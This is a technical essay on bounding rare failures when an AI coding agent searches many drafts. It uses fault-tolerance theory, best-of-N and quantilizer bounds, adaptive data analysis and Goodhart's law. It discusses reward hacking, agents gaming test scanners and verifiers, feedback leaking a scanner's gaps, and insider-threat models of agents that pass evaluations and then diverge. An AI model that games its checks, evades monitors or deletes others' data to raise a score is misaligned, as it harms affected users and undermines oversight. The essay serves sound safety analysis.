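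The coding agent's scanner could belong in either row. It resembles an auditing tool if it checks each submission once and reports only to the operator, but the same software, used by an agent with the same intentions, is closer to a reward model if it returns a verdict on every draft. The analogy is imperfect because a reward model changes the main system's weights, while the scanner only influences which drafts are kept. Still, both processes favor outputs that the helper wrongly approves.

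A low incentive does not guarantee a low risk. FAR.AI also rated imitative iterated distillation and amplification, which starts with a system trained to imitate people and strengthens it by letting it consult copies of itself. The system has little incentive to exploit its copies because it performs better when it avoids questions they are likely to get wrong. But its ability to exploit them is high because it has information about its own weaknesses, so FAR.AI rated the risk as medium. FAR.AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. They are more useful for reasoning about a design than for estimating how often it will fail.

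### Bad decisions and workarounds

Researchers had models of parties that break rules without hostility long before anyone deployed AI agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies human-made faults in computer systems by objective and, separately, by intent. A fault is malicious if the person's objective was to cause harm. A non-malicious fault can still be deliberate if it results from an intended action that was wrong. For example, a designer may accept weaker protection to save money, or an operator may knowingly break a procedure without realizing what damage might follow.

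This distinction suits the coding agent, which can deliberately write a deletion command without aiming at harm. However, Avižienis and colleagues assume that people who commit deliberate, non-malicious faults do not realize at the time that their decision is a fault. An agent that represents the loss of another team's records in its activations and submits the program anyway does not fit that description, and it does not fit the malicious class because the loss is not its objective. The taxonomy also classifies single decisions, so it cannot show how the risk changes when an agent generates a thousand candidate programs and keeps one.

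The paper's treatment of vulnerabilities is easier to apply. An outside event can harm a system only if the system already contains an internal fault that allows the harm. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion attempt to a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding. By this reasoning, a shared directory that any test program can clear is a fault whatever the agent intended, and the operator can fix it without settling that question.

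Employees who bypass security to get their work done are a closer match for an agent that accepts harm as a means. Posey and Shoss (2022), in *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, followed more than 330 remote employees over ten working days. They found that 67% of the employees reported failing to follow security policy fully at least once, with an average of one failure in every twenty job tasks. In 85% of the cases where employees knowingly broke the rules, they said they did so to do their own job better, get something they needed or help others get work done. They reported wanting to cause harm in only 3% of breaches. Because these are self-reports, they leave out violations that the employees did not notice and may understate malice.

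*Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) used a survey of computer users at work to test a model of why people knowingly break security policies without malicious intentions. Posey and Shoss later found that people broke rules more often on stressful days and when they worried that compliance would slow them down. Part of this can apply to an AI agent even if it doesn't feel stress. When a scanner rejects many harmless drafts, the agent's search gains more by getting past it, just as an employee gains more from a workaround when a policy is cumbersome.

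The coding agent can search far more than an employee, who usually has time for only a few workarounds and may worry about colleagues or a career. The agent can test a thousand variants and submit the best one, so figures from office workers cannot predict how often it will break a rule. The figures do show that a security plan that allows only for ignorance and malice would miss most knowing violations.

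### Rational and covert parties

Theorists have also proved guarantees against parties that are neither honest nor hostile. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) studies services such as shared backup, in which computers with different owners store one another's data. It sorts the computers, or nodes, into three groups. Altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when they would gain by departing from it. Rational nodes depart from it if and only if doing so increases their net benefit under a known utility function. Byzantine nodes may do anything, because they are broken, controlled by an attacker, or optimizing something unknown.

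The definition of a rational node includes the party's goal, which the streaming definitions leave out. Designers can then arrange the incentives so that following the rules serves that goal. For example, a node might prefer to send a short timeout message when it should pass on a longer request. Aiyer and colleagues balance the resources needed to send the two messages so that the node gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Their system tolerates any number of rational nodes, as long as at most (n − 2)/3 of its n nodes are Byzantine.

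The coding agent looks like a rational node, since its selection rule is known. But deleting someone's files may not change a draft's score, so a draft that does so can tie with a clean one if both pass every test. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational nodes follow the protocol in a tie, because departing from it takes effort. The agent's selection rule has no such tie-breaker, so the agent may pick either draft. The developer can break the tie by subtracting points for any change outside the project, but this works only for harms that someone has thought to penalize.

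Two further conditions are harder to meet. The developer must know the utility function, but nobody can write down everything that training has led the model to favour. Rational nodes must also act separately, because Aiyer and colleagues class colluding nodes as Byzantine. That would include copies of one agent that pool their results, and if every node in a service ran such a copy, the service would immediately exceed its limit on Byzantine nodes. Unless the developer can show that both conditions hold, they must defend against arbitrary behaviour.

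Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) considers protocols in which several parties compute a joint result, such as the outcome of an auction, while keeping their inputs private. Cryptographers usually assumed either semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn from the messages they see, or malicious ones, which may do anything. Aumann and Lindell introduced a covert party, which is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They guarantee that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, which they call the deterrence factor, but some attempts may still succeed.

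In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled versions of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it. A party that tampers with one version is caught with probability ε = 1/2. With ten versions, ε rises to 9/10. Under the weakest variant of the definition, the basic protocol takes only about twice the work of a standard protocol for semi-honest parties.

Aumann and Lindell considered limiting the guarantee to adversaries whose messages look honest. They rejected the idea because the honest parties might have no practical way to tell an adversary's messages from honest ones, and because the guarantee would not cover an adversary willing to accept even a one-in-a-million risk of detection. Their final definition covers every adversary with realistic computing power but gives a weaker guarantee against each. Aiyer and colleagues instead narrow the class of adversaries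 by specifying what most of them want.

The deterrent is unlikely to work on the coding agent as described, because the agent chooses a draft by its test score, which a later audit does not change. If the developer added the audit's result to the score, the agent would gain from programs whose deletions the audit missed. The guarantee of detection, however, does not depend on motive. If an audit caught each harmful submission independently with probability 1/2, the chance that ten would all escape notice would be less than one in a thousand. In practice, an auditor may overlook the same kind of deletion every time. Detection also helps most when someone can still restore the lost files.

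*Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) identifies another drawback of the original model: an honest party that catches another party cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi added a way to prove it. Such proof would matter if one company ran the agent and another lost the data.

### What threat models for AI agents leave out

Research on agent security has mostly focused on outside attackers. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers, 86 of them on threats to agents. Among the 77 threat papers that state the attacker's access to the model, 51.9% assume query access only and 27.3% require no access. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the dominant threat model is an outsider with no special privileges who tries to use channels the agent already reads to make it act without authorization or leak data. They attribute this focus partly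 to convenience, since such attacks are the easiest to study.

The survey includes cases without an attacker, but they fit its categories badly. It lists reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its reward is calculated, under attacks that hijack an agent's goals, although there may be no attacker. Its map of the channels through which attacks reach agents leaves out twelve papers that describe no such channel, including some on reward hacking. An agent's own search does not enter through a channel, so a map of entry points will not show it.

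The paper by Copty and colleagues comes closer to covering the coding agent. It defines an Intent Profile, a structured description of what an agent is for and what it may do, and says that "intent drift" occurs when an action violates the profile. Deleting another team's files would count as drift whatever the cause. The threat model is narrower: it assumes an adversary who tries to induce drift, either as a user or by planting content that the agent reads. Non-adversarial requests outside an agent's role are "outside the threat model", but the researchers include them in their tests so that a detector learns to tell them from attacks.

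Giving a detector the profile raised its F1 score, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, from 8% to 76% on these requests. But this result concerns what users ask for. The coding agent's user makes a proper request, and the deletion arises when the agent searches for a program that satisfies it. A detector that compares finished actions with the profile might catch the deletion. Copty and colleagues tested such a detector on more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark built around prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Those results do not show how well the detector would catch failures that arise from an agent's own search.

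Other recent work mentions the missing case without modelling it in detail. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, defines an AI attacker as an AI system acting at the direction of a human or another AI. It adds in a note that most of the proposed research would also help if a model began to behave as an attacker without direction. The agenda also reports evidence that instructions to be creative, handle errors and make sure the task gets done could be enough to enable attacks.

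Chu calls an agent an "agentic insider threat" if it acts against human intent because of goals it acquired in training, with no external adversary. By Chu's definition, such an agent behaves correctly in every evaluation and diverges only after deployment, so testing before release cannot detect it. The coding agent, by contrast, may delete files as readily during testing as in use, so a test that ran the whole process of drafting and selection often enough could find the failure.

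NIST's January 2026 request for information gives equal standing to three kinds of security risk specific to the AI models inside agents: adversarial attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten security, for example by gaming their specifications. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting for agents. If the coding agent's operator copied a threat model from the literature on outside attackers, they would inspect incoming web pages and tool outputs for hidden instructions but might not check the drafts that the agent writes for itself.

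## Calculating how much a search raises the chance of a rare failure

An operator who checks the coding agent's drafts still has to work out what a deletion rate of one in a million implies for the programs the agent submits. The rate is also hard to estimate. Two inequalities limit how much the search can raise the risk. One depends on the number of drafts the agent chooses from, and the other on the number of bits of feedback it receives. Both hold whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

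### Choosing the best of N drafts

Suppose the agent draws N drafts independently, each with probability p of falling in the failure set, and submits the one with the highest score. The submission can fail only if at least one of the N drafts would fail. All N are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, so

Pr[the submission fails] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

The last step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). With p at one in a million and N at 1,000, the middle expression is 0.0009995, so selection can raise the chance of a deletion from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

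How much the search raises the chance of failure depends on how failing drafts score. If score and failure are independent, the chance stays at p, the chance that a single draft fails. If failing drafts always outscore the others, the agent submits a failing draft whenever at least one of the thousand fails, and the chance reaches the bound. If failing drafts always score worst, the agent submits one only when all thousand fail.

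A company whose fifty copies of the agent submit 1,000 programs a day should expect about one deletion every three years if score and failure are independent, and one a day at the bound.

The limit Np holds even if the drafts are not independent. Drafts by one model for one task tend to share mistakes, so failures cluster, and a batch is less likely to contain a failure than the formula for independent drafts gives. But clustering also makes the average failure rate misleading. Suppose the rate is one in a thousand on one task in every thousand, and zero on the rest. The average is one in a million, but on the risky tasks a batch of a thousand drafts has a 63% chance of containing a failure.

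The bound also assumes that the process generating drafts doesn't change. Selecting among drafts can only return something the model already produces, but revising the model's weights or standing instructions can make a very rare output common, as Wahi (2026) discusses in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. If the coding agent keeps notes that shape its later drafts, the operator has to remeasure p as the notes change.

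### How highly a failing draft must score

A formula in *BOND* (2024), a paper on training language models to imitate this kind of selection, gives the exact probability that the best of N draws is a particular output y:

π_N(y) = π(y) · p_≤^{N−1} · Σ_{i=1}^{N} (p_< / p_≤)^{i−1}.

Here π(y) is the probability that a single draw produces y, and p_< and p_≤ are the probabilities that a draw scores below y and no higher than y, respectively. Each of the N terms in the sum is at most one, so selection multiplies the probability of any output by at most N. If ties are very rare and y outscores a fraction u of draws, the factor is about N·u^{N−1}.

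When the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is submitted, a program that outscores 99.9% of drafts is about 368 times as likely to be the one submitted as it was to come up in a single draw, while one that outscores 99% is only about 1/23 as likely. The break-even point is near 99.3%, so a search of this size raises the chance of a failure only if its score is in the top 0.7%.

Ties are common when tests only pass or fail, and the harder the tests are to pass, the more a search can raise the chance of a rare failure that passes them. If one draft in ten passes every test and the agent submits one of these, no failure becomes more than ten times as likely, however many drafts the agent writes. If only one draft in 10,000 passes, writing 1,000 drafts makes a failure that passes the tests about 950 times as likely.

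An error in the score matters only if it changes the ranking. In Wahi's example, a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount ranks the same output first as an accurate one would. When errors do change the ranking, the damage from a larger N depends on how often very large errors occur.

The bound can be far higher than the actual failure rate. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that proposes movements for a simulated robot arm. A verifier simulated each proposal, discarded those it predicted would break a safety rule, and chose the one that made the most progress on the task. The researchers added random errors of about ten centimetres to the verifier's predicted object positions and counted the decisions in which the chosen movement still broke a rule.

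Raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised that count from 95 to 161, a 1.7-fold increase. The union bound allows an increase of up to fifteenfold, because 75 candidates make fifteen groups of five and the overall winner must also win its own group.

Choosing among more candidates slightly reduced violations on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, with a verifier that weighed safety against progress, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With a perfect verifier it fell to 4.5%. But a developer who looked only at the average would have missed an increase on one task, placing a banana. There the verifier simulated an arm that responded too weakly, and violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with fifty. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed a strong effect, and it had only ten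 episodes at each setting.

### Quantilizers

The selection bound relies on a single property of the search, that it multiplies no candidate's probability by more than N. Let D be the distribution of unselected candidates and S the distribution of what the search submits. If S(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every candidate x, then adding up over the failure set F gives

Pr[failure] = Σ_{x∈F} S(x) ≤ Σ_{x∈F} D(x)/q = p/q.

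Jessica Taylor (2016), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent to have this property and called it a quantilizer. It ranks actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of D, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. If q is 1, it imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D.

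The coding agent could do something similar by writing 1,000 drafts and submitting a random one of the best 100. The batch contains 1,000p failing drafts on average. Even if all of them rank in the top 100, the submitted draft fails with probability at most 10p, or one in 100,000. However, the user is as likely to get the hundredth-best draft as the best one.

Taylor also showed, and Carey restates, that under certain assumptions no strategy has a better guarantee than a q-quantilizer. The designer knows that actions drawn from D have an average hidden loss of at most k, but not which actions cause it. A q-quantilizer's average hidden loss is then at most k/q. A strategy that raises some action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q can exceed that bound if the loss comes from that action. The result requires a limit on how much hidden good an action can do. Carey proved that if hidden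 effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating D has any guarantee.

Quantilizers had mixed results in experiments. Carey compared them with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning on three games with flawed scores. The reinforcement learners exploited the flaws in all three and got worse true results than the quantilizers. In one game, controlling a simulated hopping robot, a 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one of the three to which the guarantee applied.

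Khattar and colleagues tested a related idea by choosing at random among 75 movements, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. For the verifier that simulated too weak an arm, this cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0%. The gains were smaller when the errors were in object positions, and no single degree of randomness worked best in every case.

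*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) puts a similar restriction into the selection rule. The method penalizes a search to the extent that it raises outputs' probabilities by more than a chosen factor M. Sriraman and Block proved that, under their assumptions about the scorer, the method's performance does not get worse as N grows, whereas ordinary best-of-N's can.

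MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, lists two weaknesses of quantilizers: their behavior depends heavily on the choice of D, and ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason for the second weakness is that the increase in probability compounds. A 0.1-quantilizer can make a harmful step up to 10 times as likely, so choosing six steps separately can make a harmful six-step sequence up to a million times as likely.

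The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the same extent that it is more powerful. This is a fair description of the guarantee, since the factor that raises the chance of a rare good program can also raise the chance of a rare harmful one. The objection is less convincing about actual behaviour, because harmful programs may not score well.

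Developers often limit a search by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This is the logarithm of the factor by which the search changes an output's probability, averaged over the outputs the search submits. Wahi cites a proof that choosing the best of N drafts keeps the divergence below log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 drafts. But a limit on the average still allows a few very large factors. A different search with the same KL divergence could put 48% of its probability on programs that the original model produces once in a million drafts. To limit rare failures, a developer therefore needs to limit the largest factor rather than the average.

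### Counting what feedback can reveal

The selection bound does not cover an agent that reads each result before writing the next draft, because its later drafts no longer come from D. A different bound applies if the location of the flaw is random. Suppose the developer draws the scanner's checks at random and keeps them secret, so that any particular harmful program has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing them. The agent tries drafts against the scanner, receives m bits of feedback, and then submits a program.

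Fix the agent's own random choices. What it submits then depends only on the feedback. Since m bits can take at most 2^m values, someone could in principle list all the programs the agent might submit before the developer draws the checks. The list has at most 2^m entries, each of which fails with probability at most p, so by the union bound

Pr[the submission fails] ≤ 2^m · p.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used this argument to show how long an analyst can keep reusing one dataset. If p is one in a million, ten pass/fail results raise the limit to 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. Twenty results raise it above one, where it no longer rules anything out. Three scores on a scale from 0 to 100 also raise it above one, because they have 101³ possible combinations, and a single long error message may do the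 same.

An agent can reach the bound if each answer halves the possibilities. If the flaw lies in one of 2²⁰ places and the agent learns from each answer which half to look in, 1,024 places remain after ten answers. An agent usually learns much less from a verdict on one draft, since a rejection may rule out only that draft.

If the agent rewrites its program until the scanner accepts it, with at most N attempts, only N histories can end in a submission: acceptance on the first attempt, on the second, and so on. The bound is then Np, or one in a thousand for 1,000 attempts, even though the agent may have received 1,000 verdicts. Dwork and colleagues based their validation method, SparseValidate, on the same principle, that a long series of mostly predictable answers takes few bits to describe. If the scanner explains each rejection, the number of possible histories rises again.

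Feedback counts only if it depends on the flaw. The agent learns nothing about the scanner's checks from a long message about a missing bracket. Dwork and colleagues define a more precise measure, max-information, as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an answer can raise the probability of any particular dataset. In the scanner example, the secret checks take the place of the dataset. Further computation on the same answers cannot increase max-information, so the bound holds however long the agent thinks between tests.

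### Two meanings of one in a million

The symbol p stands for a different probability in each bound. In the selection bound, the flaw is fixed and the drafts are random, so p is the share of drafts that fail. In the feedback bound, the submission is fixed and the flaw is random, so p is the chance that the flaw lies where the submission would hit it.

Suppose the agent's environment always contains a shared directory at the same address, and one draft in a million clears it. Then p is one in a million in the selection bound but 1 in the feedback bound, because a program that clears that address causes the failure every time, and an agent that has read the documentation can write that program without feedback. An operator therefore cannot calculate the feedback bound by measuring the failure rate in sampled drafts and multiplying it by 2^m.

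The meaning of p also depends on why the flaw's location is treated as random. If the developer chooses the scanner's checks at random, p is a real probability that they can calculate. If the flaw is an accident of a classifier's training, nobody chose its location at random, and p describes only the developer's uncertainty. An agent built on a similar model may have a better idea than the developer of where the classifier goes wrong.

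Most searches should stay well below the feedback bound. An agent would reach it only if every possible history led to a different submission and each submission failed for a different location of the flaw. Most of what the coding agent learns is about whether its code works, and it has no reason to use the rest to find gaps in the scanner unless getting past the scanner raises its score.

### A useless classifier that scores 60%

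Feedback can still mislead badly without anyone intending it. Suppose a test set has 10,000 items, each labelled 0 or 1 by a fair coin. An analyst writes 1,000 classifiers that guess at random and learns each one's test score. The analyst reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below half and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The vote scores about 60% on the test set, but its accuracy on new items is still 50% because their labels are also coin flips.

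By chance, each classifier's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Reversing the classifiers that score below 50% turns every deviation into a gain, which averages about 0.4 points. On a typical item, 1,000 classifiers with 50.4% accuracy produce about eight more correct votes than incorrect ones. The standard deviation of that margin is about √1000, or 32 votes. If the margin is normally distributed, it is positive about 60% of the time.

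If the analyst had picked the best of the original classifiers, its score would have been about 51.6%. The vote does much better because it uses a little information from every score.

Woodruff and Zhou describe this method as an attack on averages computed from a sample. But an engineer does something similar by dropping the habits that hurt a test score and combining the rest, and may sincerely believe the result is a better classifier.

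The feedback bound shows how much information such an error requires. A fixed classifier with a true accuracy of 50% has a chance below 2^−288 of scoring 60% on 10,000 items. After 200 bits of feedback, the chance is still below 2^−88, and the bound stops limiting it only at 289 bits. The majority vote, a very simple procedure, uses 1,000 bits, one for each classifier, which is only about three and a half times the theoretical minimum.

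The number of questions an analyst asks is a poor substitute for the number of bits in the answers. Woodruff and Zhou also describe an analyst who asks for one average, reported to unlimited precision, in which each item contributes a different power of two. The digits of the answer reveal the whole sample. The analyst can then write a function that equals one on the sampled items and zero everywhere else, so its sample average is one even though its true average may be close to zero.

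### Error rates for reused data

Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem. An analyst asks for the averages of functions over a population, and a mechanism answers from a sample of n items. The table gives the error after t questions, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. The last column uses n = 10,000 and t = 1,000, and is useful only for comparing the rows.

| Questions and answers | Error | Example |
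|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | √(log t / n) | 0.03 |
| Adaptive, plain averages | √(t/n) | 0.32 |
| Adaptive, averages with noise | t^{1/4}/√n | 0.06 |

Zrnic and Hardt (2019) point out in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the rate in the second row is no better than that from splitting the sample into t parts and using each part once. For a given accuracy, the number of questions the sample can support grows exponentially with n in the first row, linearly in the second and quadratically in the third.

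Adding noise makes each answer describe the sample less accurately, but it also makes the sample's peculiarities harder to learn. If the mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to each score in the voting example, the analyst wrongly reverses many classifiers, and the vote's test score falls from 60% to about 52%. Researchers set the amount of noise using differential privacy, a condition under which replacing any one item in the sample barely changes the probability of any answer.

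Dwork and colleagues used noise more sparingly in a method called Thresholdout, which compares a function's average on the training data with its average on held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If not, the analyst receives a noisy value. The analyst can then ask a number of questions exponential in n, as long as they overfit no more than about n² times. A developer could apply the same idea to the coding agent by hiding some tests and reporting only whether their results agree with those of the visible tests.

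Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient mechanism can answer many more than n² adaptive questions from analysts in general, given a sample of size n. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make a mechanism with no randomness of its own fail within about n log n questions. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, such a mechanism can still answer about n² questions by extracting a few random bits from the sample and stretching them with a cryptographic generator. AI agents have realistic computing power, so a test system without a source of true randomness could still withstand their questions, but it would have to disguise its answers, whereas a typical test suite reports exact results.

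### Natural analysts

Zrnic and Hardt consider analysts who fall between the oblivious one and the adversarial one, who makes the best possible use of every answer. They describe what the analyst knows at step t as a state h_t. Each answer a_t updates the state by a rule h_{t+1} = ψ_t(h_t, a_t), and the next question depends only on the state. They restrict the update rule but not the analyst's goal.

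A progressive analyst gradually forgets. Two different states that receive the same answer move closer together by a factor λ below one:

‖ψ_t(h, a) − ψ_t(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖.

When λ is 0.9, the effect of an old answer on the analyst's state shrinks by a tenth at each step. If the state is stored to three decimal places, an answer that moved it by one unit has an effect smaller than 0.001 after 66 steps. The analyst therefore behaves as if it had seen only a limited number of recent answers, and for any constant λ below one, the error grows with √(log t), as it does for questions fixed in advance. As λ approaches one, the error returns to the ordinary adaptive rate.

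A conservative analyst is influenced less and less by new answers. Gradient descent, the standard method for training models, is an example when its step size shrinks. Each step queries the data for the average direction in which to change the model's weights, and the smaller the step, the less the answer changes them. With noisy answers, the error again depends only logarithmically on t once the steps are smaller than the precision with which the computer stores the weights.

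Satisfying that condition takes a million steps if the step size is 1/t and the computer stores six decimal places, but only twenty if the step size halves each time. Gradient descent with a constant step size can also satisfy it, but only on loss functions with a single minimum and suitable curvature.

Zrnic and Hardt also found limits to this approach. Restricting an analyst to its last few questions and answers doesn't help in general, because the analyst can encode older answers in new questions. Forgetting doesn't help either if the analyst's state has unlimited precision, because old answers can remain in ever smaller decimal places.

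The majority-vote analyst fits neither definition because it weights all scores equally and never becomes less sensitive to new ones. An AI agent with a complete log of its attempts could do the same. Zrnic and Hardt's results explain why some common optimization methods overfit less than the adversarial rates suggest, but a developer cannot assume that an agent fits either definition just because it has no malicious intent. The developer would have to show that the agent's memory fades or that it responds less to feedback over time.

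### An analyst with no inside knowledge

The proofs behind the n² limit also seemed unfair to the mechanism because they let the analyst choose the population and hide secret encryption keys in it. A real analyst who knew the population that well would hardly need to ask questions about it.

*Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) removes this advantage by splitting the adversary into a sampler and an analyst. The sampler chooses the population and gives the mechanism its sample. The analyst asks the questions and receives no information from the sampler. Both follow publicly known procedures, so the mechanism can have an exact description of how the analyst works.

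The analyst still makes every efficient mechanism fail after about n² questions, if public-key cryptography is secure. Each item in the population contains the same public key and its own private key. The analyst first learns the public key by asking for it one bit at a time. It then encrypts its remaining questions so that the mechanism can read their values only for items in its own sample. The mechanism can't compute the population average, and its answers gradually reveal which items it holds.

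Equal knowledge is therefore not enough to get past the n² limit. The balanced model limits what the adversary knows at the start, while Zrnic and Hardt limit how it uses what it learns. Neither specifies the adversary's goal. For the coding agent, the majority vote is a more realistic warning because it needs no encryption and only 1,000 questions about 10,000 items.

Nissim and colleagues also proved that any efficient attack of this kind in the balanced model requires public-key cryptography. A mechanism with unlimited computing power can break such cryptography, so no attack with the same structure can defeat every such mechanism. Whether some other attack could do so is an open question.

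## Deciding whether a failure is extremal or adversarial Goodhart

The bounds on selection and feedback hold regardless of the agent's goals, so they have to cover the case where failing drafts always score highest. Whether a developer can expect better than that depends on why a failing draft would score well. Researchers discuss this under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. The coding agent's target is its test score, which is only a proxy for the working code the developer wants, code that also leaves other people's files alone.

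### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described them with simple models. A regulator wants states of the world in which some goal G is high, but can observe only a metric M, and therefore accepts any state in which M reaches a threshold. The link between M and G can then fail in four ways:

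- Regressional: M equals G plus noise. States with a high M tend to have favourable noise as well as a high G, so G is usually lower than M suggests.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship. Someone who sites windmills using measured wind speeds may build so many that they slow the wind.
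- Adversarial: an agent with different goals from the regulator's breaks the relationship.

Extremal effects come in two forms. In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the metric is a simplification that works only near the cases used to build it. A reviewer who has seen only programs of 50 to 100 lines may learn that longer ones handle more cases, and then overrate a program of 5,000 lines. In the second, a change in regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point a:

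G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. For the coding agent, suppose a higher pass rate means better code up to 95%, but the last few tests are unreliable and pass only when a shared directory is empty. Above 95%, a higher score then indicates that the program has cleared the directory, and y is far below x, whether or not anyone intended this.

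Adversarial effects involve a second party, and Manheim and Garrabrant again describe two cases. In adversarial misalignment, an agent applies its own selection knowing that the regulator will later select on M. Their model gives the regulator (R) and the agent (A) a metric each:

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.

X is the part of the regulator's metric unrelated to the regulator's goal. If X is equally likely to be positive or negative, a high M_A is little evidence of a high G_A, because the product of G_A and X is also positive when both are negative. But the regulator keeps only states with a high M_R, in which X tends to be positive. Among those states, a high M_A indicates a high G_A, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal. Suppose a model's goal is for its programs to depend on a particular outside service, and it can predict that reviewers will overrate long comments.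 If it used the service only in heavily commented programs, the reviewers would spread the service by choosing the drafts they liked.

The other case is the cobra effect, named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The regulator gives the agent a reason to raise the metric, and the agent does so in a way that defeats the regulator's purpose. Breeding cobras does this by changing the causes behind the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant also define a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only selects for the metric it has been given, and this selection produces extremal effects or worsens regressional ones.

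The coding agent closely fits that last definition. The developer made the test score the agent's objective, and the agent selected for that score so strongly that it reached the region where the tests are unreliable. Under the taxonomy, the deletion therefore counts as adversarial Goodhart, although its mechanism is extremal.

### One deletion, two descriptions

The deletion is both an extremal and an adversarial effect. From the agent's side it is extremal, because the agent was looking for a high score and the highest-scoring draft happened to lie where the score no longer tracked good code. It is also adversarial from the designer's side, because a party with a different goal applied optimization pressure to the designer's metric until it failed.

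*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum essay, raises two objections that bear on this overlap. The first is that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. The second is that the taxonomy defines regressional and extremal effects statistically but adversarial ones in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. The essay largely withdraws the second objection because Goodhart effects may be too varied for any single formalism. To address the first, it proposes finer divisions, including one between a reward whose highest point is in the wrong place and a reward that only pushes the wrong way locally. Its example of the latter is an agent that was learning to cross a room and lost points so often that it learned to walk out of bounds and end the episode at zero.

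Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had admitted the adversarial category needed more work. He later took the view that a single agent could also produce any failure that involves several agents, but that with several agents the cause is misaligned goals or poor coordination. This seems right, and it explains why the categories overlap. "Extremal" describes how the proxy diverged from the goal and "adversarial" describes who caused the divergence, so a developer can ask both questions about the same deletion.

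Extremal and adversarial failures have different remedies. If a failure is only extremal, the developer can search less, check how well the score tracks quality among the highest-scoring drafts, or repair the unreliable tests. After the repair, only an agent that wants the directory empty would look for a new way to empty it. Such an agent would also need fewer attempts, because it can aim at the few high-scoring cases where the developer's metric is weakest, so limiting the number of drafts gives less protection against it.

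### A score equal to value plus error

How much a developer should limit an extremal search depends on how large the errors in the score can get. Let V be the true value of a draft, X the error in its score, and U = V + X the score. Assume for now that V and X are independent.

If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

E[V | U = t] = t · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

The fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from value. It is also the slope, Cov(V, U)/Var(U), of the best prediction of V from U, which is a straight line because V and U are jointly normal. The covariance is σ_V² when the error is independent of the value. If value and error vary equally, a draft that scores 6 is worth 3 on average. A developer who expected 6 would be disappointed, but a draft that scores 5 is worth even less, 2.5 on average. This is regressional Goodhart, which requires the developer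 to discount the scores but gives no reason to stop searching.

Heavy-tailed errors behave very differently. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that enormous values are rare but not absurdly so. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and the value has a much lighter tail, extreme selection gains nothing:

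E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The precise conditions are that V has a finite mean, X is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t.

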